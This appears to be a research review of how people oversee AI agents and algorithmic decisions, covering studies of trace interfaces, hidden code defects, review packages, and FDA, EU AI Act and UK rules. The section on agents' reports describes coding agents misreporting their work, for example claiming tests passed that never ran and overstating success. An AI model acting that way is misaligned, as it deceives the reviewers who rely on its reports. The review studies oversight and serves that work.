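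The increase in confidence is a concern because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again. The estimate comes from only 11 missed errors with each interface, and its confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The gain in speed is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero.

The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. This made the agent's claims look like the results of an inspection. Participants also tended to check the parts with clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. A list verified independently of the agent might work better, but the study did not test one.

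However, many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden an advantage of the new interface. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

### Opening the web pages the agent used

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer, with the agent's search terms and filters already in place, and highlights the relevant parts. An ordinary source link often opens a page without these settings. In one example, someone asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. With HANSEL, the reviewer can see the wrong location on the page, change it, and get the right results, which they couldn't do with a screenshot or description.

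The tool also gives reviewers less to read. In 96 recorded web tasks, agents averaged about 12 steps, and only a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. A language model selects the pages to show. It found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant.

Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with the agent's answer and source links. They could see the full trace in every task. They had to submit a correct answer themselves, not just spot mistakes.

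| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Average time for a correct final answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The gain in speed was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. As with the Magentic-UI interface, people's confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues averaged confidence over all answers, so it's unclear how sure people were when they were wrong.

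People with source links often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, which was slow but gave them an independent check. With HANSEL, they reached half of their correct answers without leaving the tool. Some checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

HANSEL leaves out failed searches by design. In the aquarium task, a reviewer would probably see pages for the other prices but none for the youth price, and would have to notice that it was missing. Missing evidence is easier to notice when an agent has answered entirely from memory, because HANSEL then has no pages to show.

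A diagram of the trace brought a larger improvement in a different kind of test. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with a diagram that marked failed actions in red, and 76% with the ordinary text log. The diagram also cut their time by more than half. But participants knew from the questions what to look for and did not have to decide whether to accept a result. The diagram also would not mark an estimated ticket price in red, because no action fails when an agent makes an estimate.

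### Hidden defects in code that passed its checks

Code should be easier to review than web research, because a reviewer can run it and see what happens. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

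Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones.

In one task, the code had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A member who had paid $50 and received $50 back would have a total of $50 instead of zero. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. The researchers tracked how far participants got towards finding and fixing each defect.

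| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The hardest part was knowing what to test. Most participants were clearly making some effort, but in 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. They usually fixed a defect once they had evidence that exposed it (26 of 35), but almost never without that evidence (2 of 36).

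The automatic checks misled people because all the code with hidden defects passed, as did all the correct code. A pass could rule out an obvious failure, but it couldn't help reviewers tell these two kinds of code apart. One participant said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, as the task required, and found that the code failed when they tested it. A reviewer who sees "all checks passed" therefore also needs to know which requirements the checks covered.

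Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects. Programming skill seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

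The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time, but only 8% fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall figure of 39% would have been quite different with another set of defects.

A recent failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people. Over the whole study, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

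Seeing their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they learned which of their solutions were wrong. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks produced evidence of the defect, although they did not check more often. Practice could also explain the improvement, since nobody did the second half without this feedback.

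### What an agent's own report leaves out

Developers often rely on the report an agent writes when it finishes, without reading the trace or all of the code. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

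A useful summary has to leave most things out, so this ratio is not a fault in itself. More worryingly, when an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actual work. A developer who had approved the plan could compare it with the report and find that they matched. This measure of resemblance is crude, because it used only broad types of action such as reading, writing and running commands.

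Some reports also contained claims that the agent had never checked. One included the statement "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent had only read and searched files. Another described a new set of proposed code changes, but the trace contained no command that would have created it.

To estimate how often agents make false or unsupported claims about their work, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records. At least one such claim appeared in 162 of them (37%). This count includes claims that went beyond the evidence, some of which may have been true. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. For example, one agent reported that its change ensured certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server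 and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction to create the tables.

Agents' reports of failure appear to be more reliable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, compared final reports with the recorded work. The record contradicted nine reports of completion but none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start by checking the claims of success.

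Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trace. It scored 93% on a measure that combines false alarms and missed problems, about 13 points more than the same model scored when asked only to look for unfaithful claims. Such a detector could provide the independent check that the ticks in Magentic-UI lacked, but it can't flag a problem the report never mentions.

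*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these omissions by having an AI model answer questions about an agent's work on 37 coding tasks. The model scored 52% using the agent's reports, 74% using everything displayed in the terminal window, and 93% using the full record. In the 30 tasks where the final code passed hidden tests, it still scored 35 points lower with the reports than with the full record. The gap was about as large for questions that two other AI models considered relevant to supervision.

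A person would probably gain less from the full record than the AI model did, since she would have to read it all. But the reports sometimes left out things she would want to know. While working on Django, a widely used web framework, one agent found that changing a password could cause a server error for some users on their other devices. The agent did not explain this risk in its progress reports. The explanation was in the full record, but a developer who had read only the reports would not have known to look for it.

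## Proposed review packages for agents, and where configuration belongs

An agent's report can leave out a risk that would have changed the reviewer's mind. Several papers from 2026 therefore propose specifying in advance what the reviewer receives, instead of letting the agent choose. One of the most detailed proposals is for computer networks, where a single wrong setting can cut off a whole company. It comes from *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that run networks and online services. The survey proposes that anyone approving a change should see six things: the change itself, its preconditions, the completed checks, a plan for installing it in stages, the conditions for undoing it, and links to evidence.

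### One firewall change

A firewall checks each connection against an ordered list of rules, and usually the first rule that matches decides whether the connection is allowed or blocked. Suppose staff at six branch offices can't open a new payroll website, and an agent proposes a rule to let them through. The review package might look like this.

| Part | Contents | What the reviewer can verify | What she takes on trust |
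|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Above rule 41, add: allow the branch networks to reach the payroll server | The addresses and the rule's position | That the system will install exactly this rule |
| Preconditions | Nobody has edited the rules since 09:10; the payroll department agrees | The time of the last recorded edit; the department's message | That nobody made an unrecorded edit |
| Completed checks | Branches can reach payroll: pass. The internet cannot: pass. No traffic goes in circles: pass | Which questions the checks asked, and whether a rerun gives the same answers | That the checking software has an accurate model of the network |
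| Staged rollout | One office for 30 minutes, then the other five | Which office goes first, and for how long | That a problem at the other five would also appear at the first |
| Rollback triggers | Restore the old rules if over 2% of connections fail for one minute | Whether this would detect the harm she fears | That the monitoring works and the old rules will reload |
| Links to evidence | The staff request; a log of blocked connections | The original entries | That the agent didn't leave out entries pointing to another cause |

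This change is a mistake. The branch networks include guest Wi-Fi, and rule 41 blocks guests from all internal servers. The new rule comes before rule 41, so anyone in a branch waiting room could reach the payroll server. All three checks pass because none of them tests guest access. The rollback won't start either, since the guests' connections succeed. The reviewer can catch the error only if the package shows rule 41 alongside the proposed change. Placing the new rule directly below rule 41 would let staff through while still blocking guests.

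Both positions pass the same checks but treat guests differently. Bilal and colleagues argue that in this situation the agent must ask what the user wants instead of picking a reasonable default. They also suggest a risk score that takes account of what the checks left out:

risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Reach is the potential impact of the change, novelty is how far it differs from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the checks test what the change alters. The organisation has to choose the weights α, β and γ. If the new rule affects four groups of addresses and the checks tried only three, coverage might be 75%. A reviewer who saw that figure beside "all checks passed" would know that part of the change remains untested.

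The preconditions matter because a check applies only to the rules it examined. If someone edits the list at 09:30, the results no longer apply to the firewall. The rollout plan matters because a network can be safe before and after a change but not during it, so Bilal and colleagues want the required properties to hold at every intermediate step.

The proposal includes an example, with invented numbers, of how an organisation could test its rollback. In 40 trial installations, 20 harmful and 20 harmless, the rollback starts in 18 of the harmful cases and 2 of the harmless ones. A reviewer needs both rates, because a system that rolled back installations at random could also do so in half the trials.

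The package is a design that Bilal and colleagues have not tested. Their survey includes 13 working systems, five of which could propose changes or carry out limited ones. No study followed any of these systems through the full sequence of proposal, independent checking, execution and rollback. Bilal and colleagues also found no study focused mainly on how well people supervise such agents over a long period.

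In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) describe a browser tool that shows code changes in context. A user can open the whole file around a proposed edit, approve some parts and ask the agent to rewrite others. They demonstrated the tool on three tasks but did not run a controlled user study.

### Separating checked facts from the agent's account

The firewall package doesn't show where each line came from. "The payroll department agrees" could come from an approvals database or from the agent. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that the agent break its explanation into separate claims, which a server compares with its own records of the user's request, the policy and the exact command. The server then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person.

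| What the agent states | What the server does |
|---|---|
| The tool, target and destination | Blocks the action if they contradict its records |
| The policy rule that permits the action | Compares it with the current policy |
| The risk level | Uses its own rating, and sends the action to a person if the agent understated the risk |
| That it is very uncertain | Sends the action to a person |
| That it is fairly certain | Gives this no weight |
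| A summary of the purpose | Leaves it as unverified text |

For quantities, the actual amount must not exceed the claimed amount, which must not exceed the authorised amount. Suppose a user authorises an export of up to 50 customer records. A command to export 30, described as "up to 40", passes because 30 ≤ 40 ≤ 50. A command to export 500, described as 500, fails because the description, though accurate, exceeds what the user authorised.

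Zhu and Wang tested the idea on 136 scenarios they had written, 96 of which contained a contradiction serious enough to block. When the agent only had to supply some written justification, 60 of the 96 were not blocked. Comparing the main claims with the command reduced this to 35, and the full comparison blocked all 96. The correct answers came from the same rules the software follows, so the result shows that it applies those rules correctly but not that it would catch real agents' mistakes.

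No human reviewers took part. Zhu and Wang warn that a verified package could make people more confident even when the server's own records are wrong, a risk that also applies to the green ticks in Magentic-UI. They recommend displaying failed checks prominently and measuring how often people approve unsafe actions rather than how much they trust the display. In the firewall example, the server could confirm that the rule matches a request for "branch network access", but it could not detect that the requester had forgotten about the guests.

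### Different records for different people

People other than the engineer who approves the firewall rule may need to know about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes several records of each action, all carrying the same identifier so that anyone can trace them to the same event.

| Reader | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| The user | The important steps, the current state and what can still be changed |
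| Developers | The agent's detailed steps and errors |
| Auditors | The versions of the model, its surrounding software and the policy; the account's permissions; approvals and overrides |
| People affected by the action | The part that involved them, its stated basis, who is responsible and how to get it corrected |

This division puts most of the configuration in the auditor's record. For someone approving an action in advance, Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing the exact effect, the records it would change, the policy behind it and any uncertainty. The approval request has to arrive while the action can still be stopped, such as before a payment goes through.

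The study examined 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources from developers and researchers. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described its activity records. Only six made clear when someone could intervene before an important action, four made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent, and two made clear how to undo or repair an action. One person did most of the coding, the sample was not representative, and the systems may have unpublished controls. The study had no data from users, so it can't show whether separate records improve anyone's decisions.

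### Looking for ambiguities, adjustments and limits

Even a well-organised record may not tell the reviewer which of the agent's many choices deserve her attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use an AI monitor to look for them in three reviews. For the firewall change, the reviews might raise these points:

- **Ambiguity:** The request for "branch offices" doesn't say whether guests are included.
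- **Adjustment:** The agent planned to start with the smallest office but found it offline and chose the largest.
- **Result:** The agent confirmed that the payroll page opens, but not that staff can log in.

Sun and colleagues' software groups related pieces of the agent's record and links each piece to its source. A language model then decides what to raise with the user. They tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, showing each model only what came before the objection. With the ordinary record, the models found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. With the organised record, every model improved and the range rose to 37% to 61%, but the best model still missed all the relevant evidence in 39 sessions.

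Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was also given the reviews for five research tasks. It told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. These were selected cases, so they don't show how often the reviews would help or how many unnecessary questions the reviews would raise.

None of these five papers reports an experiment comparing what people approve and reject with and without the proposed package. A sensible design may not work, since some of the trace displays tested in trials raised confidence more clearly than accuracy.

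### Settings that change the right decision

Some of the problems in the Codex tasks came from settings. In one task, a new method scored higher than the old one, but the two had different search budgets, so the method might not have caused the gain. In another, a failure triggered backup code that changed the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. A reviewer who had approved the original settings would not have known about the change.

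The same display can justify approval under one configuration and not under another, as these invented examples show.

| Setting | What the reviewer sees | Approval is right if | Approval is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Risk score: 3" | In this version, changes scoring 3 rarely cause failures | An update changed the scale, and 3 is now high |
| Instructions | "No warnings" | The agent had to report every warning | The agent had to omit minor warnings, and treated guest access as minor |
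| Thresholds | "Automatic rollback: on" | It starts when 2% of connections fail | It starts when 50% fail |
| Permissions | "Apply to all available firewalls" | The agent's account can reach only the six branches | The account can reach every firewall in the company |
| Data sources | "Checked against current rules" | The check read the live firewalls | The check read last month's saved copy |
| Tools | "Internet cannot reach payroll" | The checker tests both types of internet address | The checker tests only the older type |

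One of Sun and colleagues' cases is a real example of the data-source problem. Tests of a connection to an outside service passed because the software had reused a saved response and never contacted the service.

A package that reports "passed" should also record which version of the checking software produced the result, because a newer version can reach a different verdict on the same claims. Zhu and Wang had saved the claims that four families of language models produced in 224 attempts in July 2026. When they rechecked those claims with a newer version of their software, 56 verdicts changed. Forty-seven went from human review to blocked, five from allowed to review, and four from allowed to blocked.

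### Every setting, or only the changes?

A reviewer could see the whole configuration or only the settings that differ from an approved baseline. Showing only the differences would save time. If there are 40 settings and each takes three seconds to check, the full list adds two minutes to every decision, or 100 minutes to a day with 50 decisions. The full list would also look nearly the same each time, so the reviewer would have little reason to keep reading it.

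A list of differences from the baseline can miss a problem in three ways. First, the baseline may be wrong. If a bank approves a baseline for personal loans that contains the refusal threshold for business loans, the error won't show up as a difference. Second, the fault may lie outside the recorded settings, as it did when Allegheny County's data feed returned false zeros. Third, a normal setting can be dangerous in a particular case. An account with access to every firewall may be part of the baseline, but the reviewer needs to know about it when the command is "apply to all available firewalls".

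Indirect evidence from other kinds of display favours showing less. In the apartment experiments, information overload was a plausible reason people missed an odd layout, and a specific warning helped. AI monitors also did worse on longer sessions. In Sun and colleagues' test, three models given the ordinary record found relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. But reviewers could take an empty list of differences as reassurance, as some clinicians seem to have done with withheld predictions.

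For someone approving a single action, the differences are probably the better choice, provided the display also makes clear what the software compared. For example:

> 38 of 40 settings were compared with the baseline approved on 3 November. The rollback limit changed from 2% to 20%. The checker version and the source of the address list were not recorded.

The last part follows the rule in Zhu and Wang's design that a missing fact counts as unknown, never as a match. The software should take these values from the run itself, because an agent or its backup code can change a setting after the work starts. The screen should show any setting that determines how far this action reaches or whether anyone can undo it, even if the setting matches the baseline.

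Someone who can test the system should still review the full configuration before the organisation adopts the baseline, and again after each update. Auditors also need the complete record for each action so they can later find every decision made under a faulty setting.

### Privacy and secrecy

Some of this information could do harm if the wrong person saw it. A full list of firewall rules would help an attacker, and a log of blocked connections can reveal which websites an employee tried to visit. Bilal and colleagues note that even anonymised records can identify someone through a rare pattern of events. They want organisations to remove secrets and limit access before the data reaches the model, because filtering the model's answer afterwards is too late.

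In the ordinary record, Zhu and Wang replace raw messages, customer records and the model's prompts with digests, which are short codes calculated from the originals. An auditor can use a digest to confirm that a document hasn't changed, but can't read the document from it, so the organisation has to keep the original under tighter access if anyone may need to investigate. Zhu and Wang also advise giving the agent less detail than auditors get about why an action failed, since an attacker who controls the agent could use that detail to find a way past the checks.

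Shi and DiFranzo add that detailed records of an agent's work can become surveillance of the agent's users. They recommend limiting who can see each record and how long the organisation keeps it, but keeping it long enough for an affected person to discover the action and challenge it.

Every omission also reduces what the reviewer can check. If the reviewer is an outside contractor and the company hides rule 41 from her, she can't see that the new rule overrides it. The package should at least state that it leaves out some rules. Better still, the software could answer the relevant question without revealing the rules: "Can guests reach the payroll server after this change? Yes." If nobody thought to include that question, the approval should go to someone who is allowed to see the rules.

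## What law and regulators require reviewers to be given

Some laws require companies to give reviewers part of the review package. The American, European and British rules on review almost entirely cover what information reviewers must get, rather than whether they catch errors with it. A bank could satisfy such a rule by giving its loan officers a manual that nobody opens. If a law also required the bank to prove that officers catch wrong refusals, the bank would have to slip known mistakes into their work and count how many they stopped.

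### Medical software that a doctor can check for herself

US law treats much medical software as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it, and the company may need clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. Exempt software can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

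The information that software shows a doctor helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. A company that shows her too little can still sell its software, but must follow the rules for devices. Software that reads X-rays is a device whatever it displays, so a product like CheXpert would be one with or without heat maps.

The FDA reissued its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and companies may enable independent review in other ways. The table applies the FDA's recommendations to one of its examples, software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. The details in the last column are invented.

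| Subject | What the FDA recommends disclosing | What the doctor might read |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, users and patients | "For adults with kidney failure; not for emergencies" |
| Inputs | The information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be | "Needs a kidney function test from the past 30 days" |
| Logic | The general method, in plain language | "Compares the patient's record with the treatment guideline" |
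| Data | Enough about the underlying data to judge whether they represent her patients | "The guideline draws on studies with few patients over 80" |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including groups with untested or variable performance | "Not tested in patients with a previous transplant" |
| Limits in this case | Relevant facts about the patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | "No potassium result on file" |

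The FDA also recommends showing how the logic applied to the particular patient. To avoid information overload, it advises companies to put the most useful information first and make the rest available on request.

The last row is probably the most useful for catching a wrong recommendation, because it concerns the patient the doctor is treating. A similar warning might have helped the Allegheny call screeners if the software had recognised the false zeros as missing data. The logic row is probably less useful, since seeing the formula helped people little in the apartment experiments.

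Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, describes two products that fail the test. One, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the developer validated it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The other ranks treatments for depression using published studies. The doctor can see the inputs but doesn't get the full study reports or learn which studies best match her patient.

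Access to those reports would let her check the ranking, but she might not. In one trial, physicians were much more likely to accept wrong advice from a language model when the advice came with a citation.

An official said at a public briefing on the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that software built on a language model can also qualify for the exemption if it sufficiently enables independent review. The software's written account of how it applied a guideline could differ from what it actually did, so a link to the relevant passage would be more useful.

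### Urgent decisions

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the FDA's test no matter how much information it discloses, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review that information. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease might avoid device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information.

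At the briefing, the official added that a product can qualify even if it is used in acute care or makes a 24-hour prediction. Qualification depends on whether the doctor has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

This part of the test covers whether a reviewer can use the package as well as what it contains. But it deals mainly with how urgent each decision is, and a heavy workload can leave a doctor just as short of time. In the FDA's examples of acceptable products, the company expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training", but a doctor with 60 routine recommendations to review in an afternoon may not have enough time.

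### How much proof the FDA asks for

The statutory test depends on what the company intends its software to do. According to the guidance, developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether doctors can review the basis of a recommendation. When asked at the briefing what kind of testing would be enough, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might request information about usability testing if it doubted that a product qualified.

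A usability test could show that doctors find and understand the list of inputs without showing that they reject wrong recommendations. Two displays could both pass the test even if doctors caught 20 of 50 errors with one and only 10 with the other. Validation studies don't necessarily measure whether doctors catch errors either, because they may test only the algorithm.

The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments before issuing a final order. One factor it must consider is whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's recommendations. Evidence that doctors miss errors could therefore matter, but at that stage the FDA has to justify regulating the software.

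### What Europe's AI Act gives an overseer

The EU's AI Act puts its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. One example in the European Commission's *AI Act* is credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. But the Act might not cover the German rating systems described earlier, because it excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Suppose instead that the loan officer's bank uses a system that learned from past loans.

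Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to give the deployer, here the bank, instructions that describe the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider tested it, known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people, the input data the system needs, and how to interpret its output.

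Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do the following, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows it has no field for severance money, and can notice a sudden rise in refusals |
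| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she may be inclined to follow a red light |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80%" is the chance of default or the system's confidence in refusing |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can approve the loan despite the red light |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt it if the income data stop arriving |

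The Act also requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement matters because information is of little use to an officer who expects to get in trouble for overriding the system, as some of the Allegheny staff did.

None of this ensures that the officer sees the severance agreement. Articles 13 and 14 mostly concern information about the system, while the experiments give more support to providing independent information about the case. An officer who understood the system's limits might ask the customer about other money, but the Act leaves that step to her or the bank.

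The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it may sound, because it covers only awareness of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough. They argue that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A bank might train its officers about automation bias and still give them only two minutes per case. Knowing about a danger also doesn't reliably make people careful, as the survey of developers who use coding agents suggested.

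Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer caught 40% of false matches independently of the other, both would miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so together they would stop 64%. The gain would be smaller if they tended to miss the same cases, as human testers and the automated check in Claude Code did. The rule does not require anyone to measure how many false matches the two reviewers stop.

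### Delayed rules and unfinished standards

Banks don't have to comply with these articles yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

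One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

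A draft standard on human oversight came out in August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, includes clauses on overloaded overseers, support for interpreting outputs, and "Testing for automation bias". If the final version of that last clause required companies to count how many wrong outputs overseers accept, it would go beyond what the Act clearly requires.

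Official guidance is also incomplete. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promised further guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, offers practical but non-binding advice until the standards are ready.

Inspectors will need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well overseers perform. With a checklist, an inspector might confirm that the loan screen shows the system's limits and has an override button. In an experiment, the bank might add 50 wrong refusals to its officers' ordinary work. If the officers caught 20, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence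 interval of about 26% to 54%. Narrowing that interval to 36% to 44% would take about 500 planted errors. The bank would also have to count how many correct refusals the officers overturned.

### Six explanations for two audiences

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* in 2020. The guidance divides explanations into six types. The examples again use the refused loan.

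| Type | What it explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | "You have no regular income" |
| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | "Contact the lending team" |
| Data | What data the decision used, and how | "Monthly income: €0" |
| Fairness | How the organisation guards against bias, and whether it treated this person equitably | "We compare refusal rates by age group" |
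| Safety and performance | How the organisation keeps the system accurate, reliable and secure | "We test its accuracy every three months" |
| Impact | How the organisation considers the effects on people and society | "We review how refusals affect customers near retirement" |

The guidance serves both the people a decision affects and the staff who use the system. Staff may have to decide whether to follow a result and also explain it to a customer. The guidance recommends training staff to avoid trusting the system too much or too little. It is advice about explaining decisions, and it doesn't require organisations to measure how many errors their staff catch with the six explanations.

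The same explanation can be more useful to the customer than to the loan officer. "Monthly income: €0" may look normal to an officer who sees many applicants without an income. The customer would know at once that the figure left out his severance money and pension, and he has the documents to prove it. Showing him the data before the bank makes a final decision could catch the error.

### An affected person's right to an explanation

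EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified this right in a case involving the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

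The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would decide how much she could see.

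This right lets the customer understand the decision and challenge it. A reviewer needs different information because she has to find mistakes in many people's cases, usually before the decisions take effect. The statement "With a monthly income of €1,500, you would have been approved" shows the customer which fact to dispute. It shows the loan officer what the system would do with another income, but not whether the recorded income of zero is correct. The officer may also need material that the bank can't give the customer, such as another person's records or the signs it uses to detect fraud.

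Adding a reviewer can also affect the customer's rights, because the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies to automated decisions. The same court had decided in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So a bank can't assume that the customer loses that right because an officer signs each refusal. The AI Act will add a separate right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, even when a person makes the final decision.

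### Are rules about human oversight a false comfort?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, support any planned human oversight with evidence that it works, and let the public review that justification.

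Much of the later evidence supports his first objection, including the hospital trial with a biased model and the test of permission prompts in Claude Code. The Allegheny staff are the main counterexample, but a rule about explaining the algorithm would not have given them the sources they relied on.

The regulators' best answer to Green is that reviewers need information and aren't meant to be the only safeguard. A screener can't spot a false zero if the screen doesn't show the values the tool used. The AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, so some protection remains when an overseer misses an error. Regulators could add that a single test proves little, because catch rates depend heavily on the reviewers and the errors, as they did in the experiment with hidden coding defects.

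This is a good argument against setting one pass mark for every workplace, but not against measuring. A hospital or bank could plant errors in its own reviewers' work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and give the regulator the results. The argument is also weaker for the American exemption, which frees software from FDA regulation as a device partly because doctors can check it. The exemption excludes images and urgent decisions, which limits the danger, but wrong advice about a routine prescription can still do serious harm. When the FDA doubts that a product qualifies, it could ask for a usability test that includes wrong recommendations and counts how many the doctors reject.
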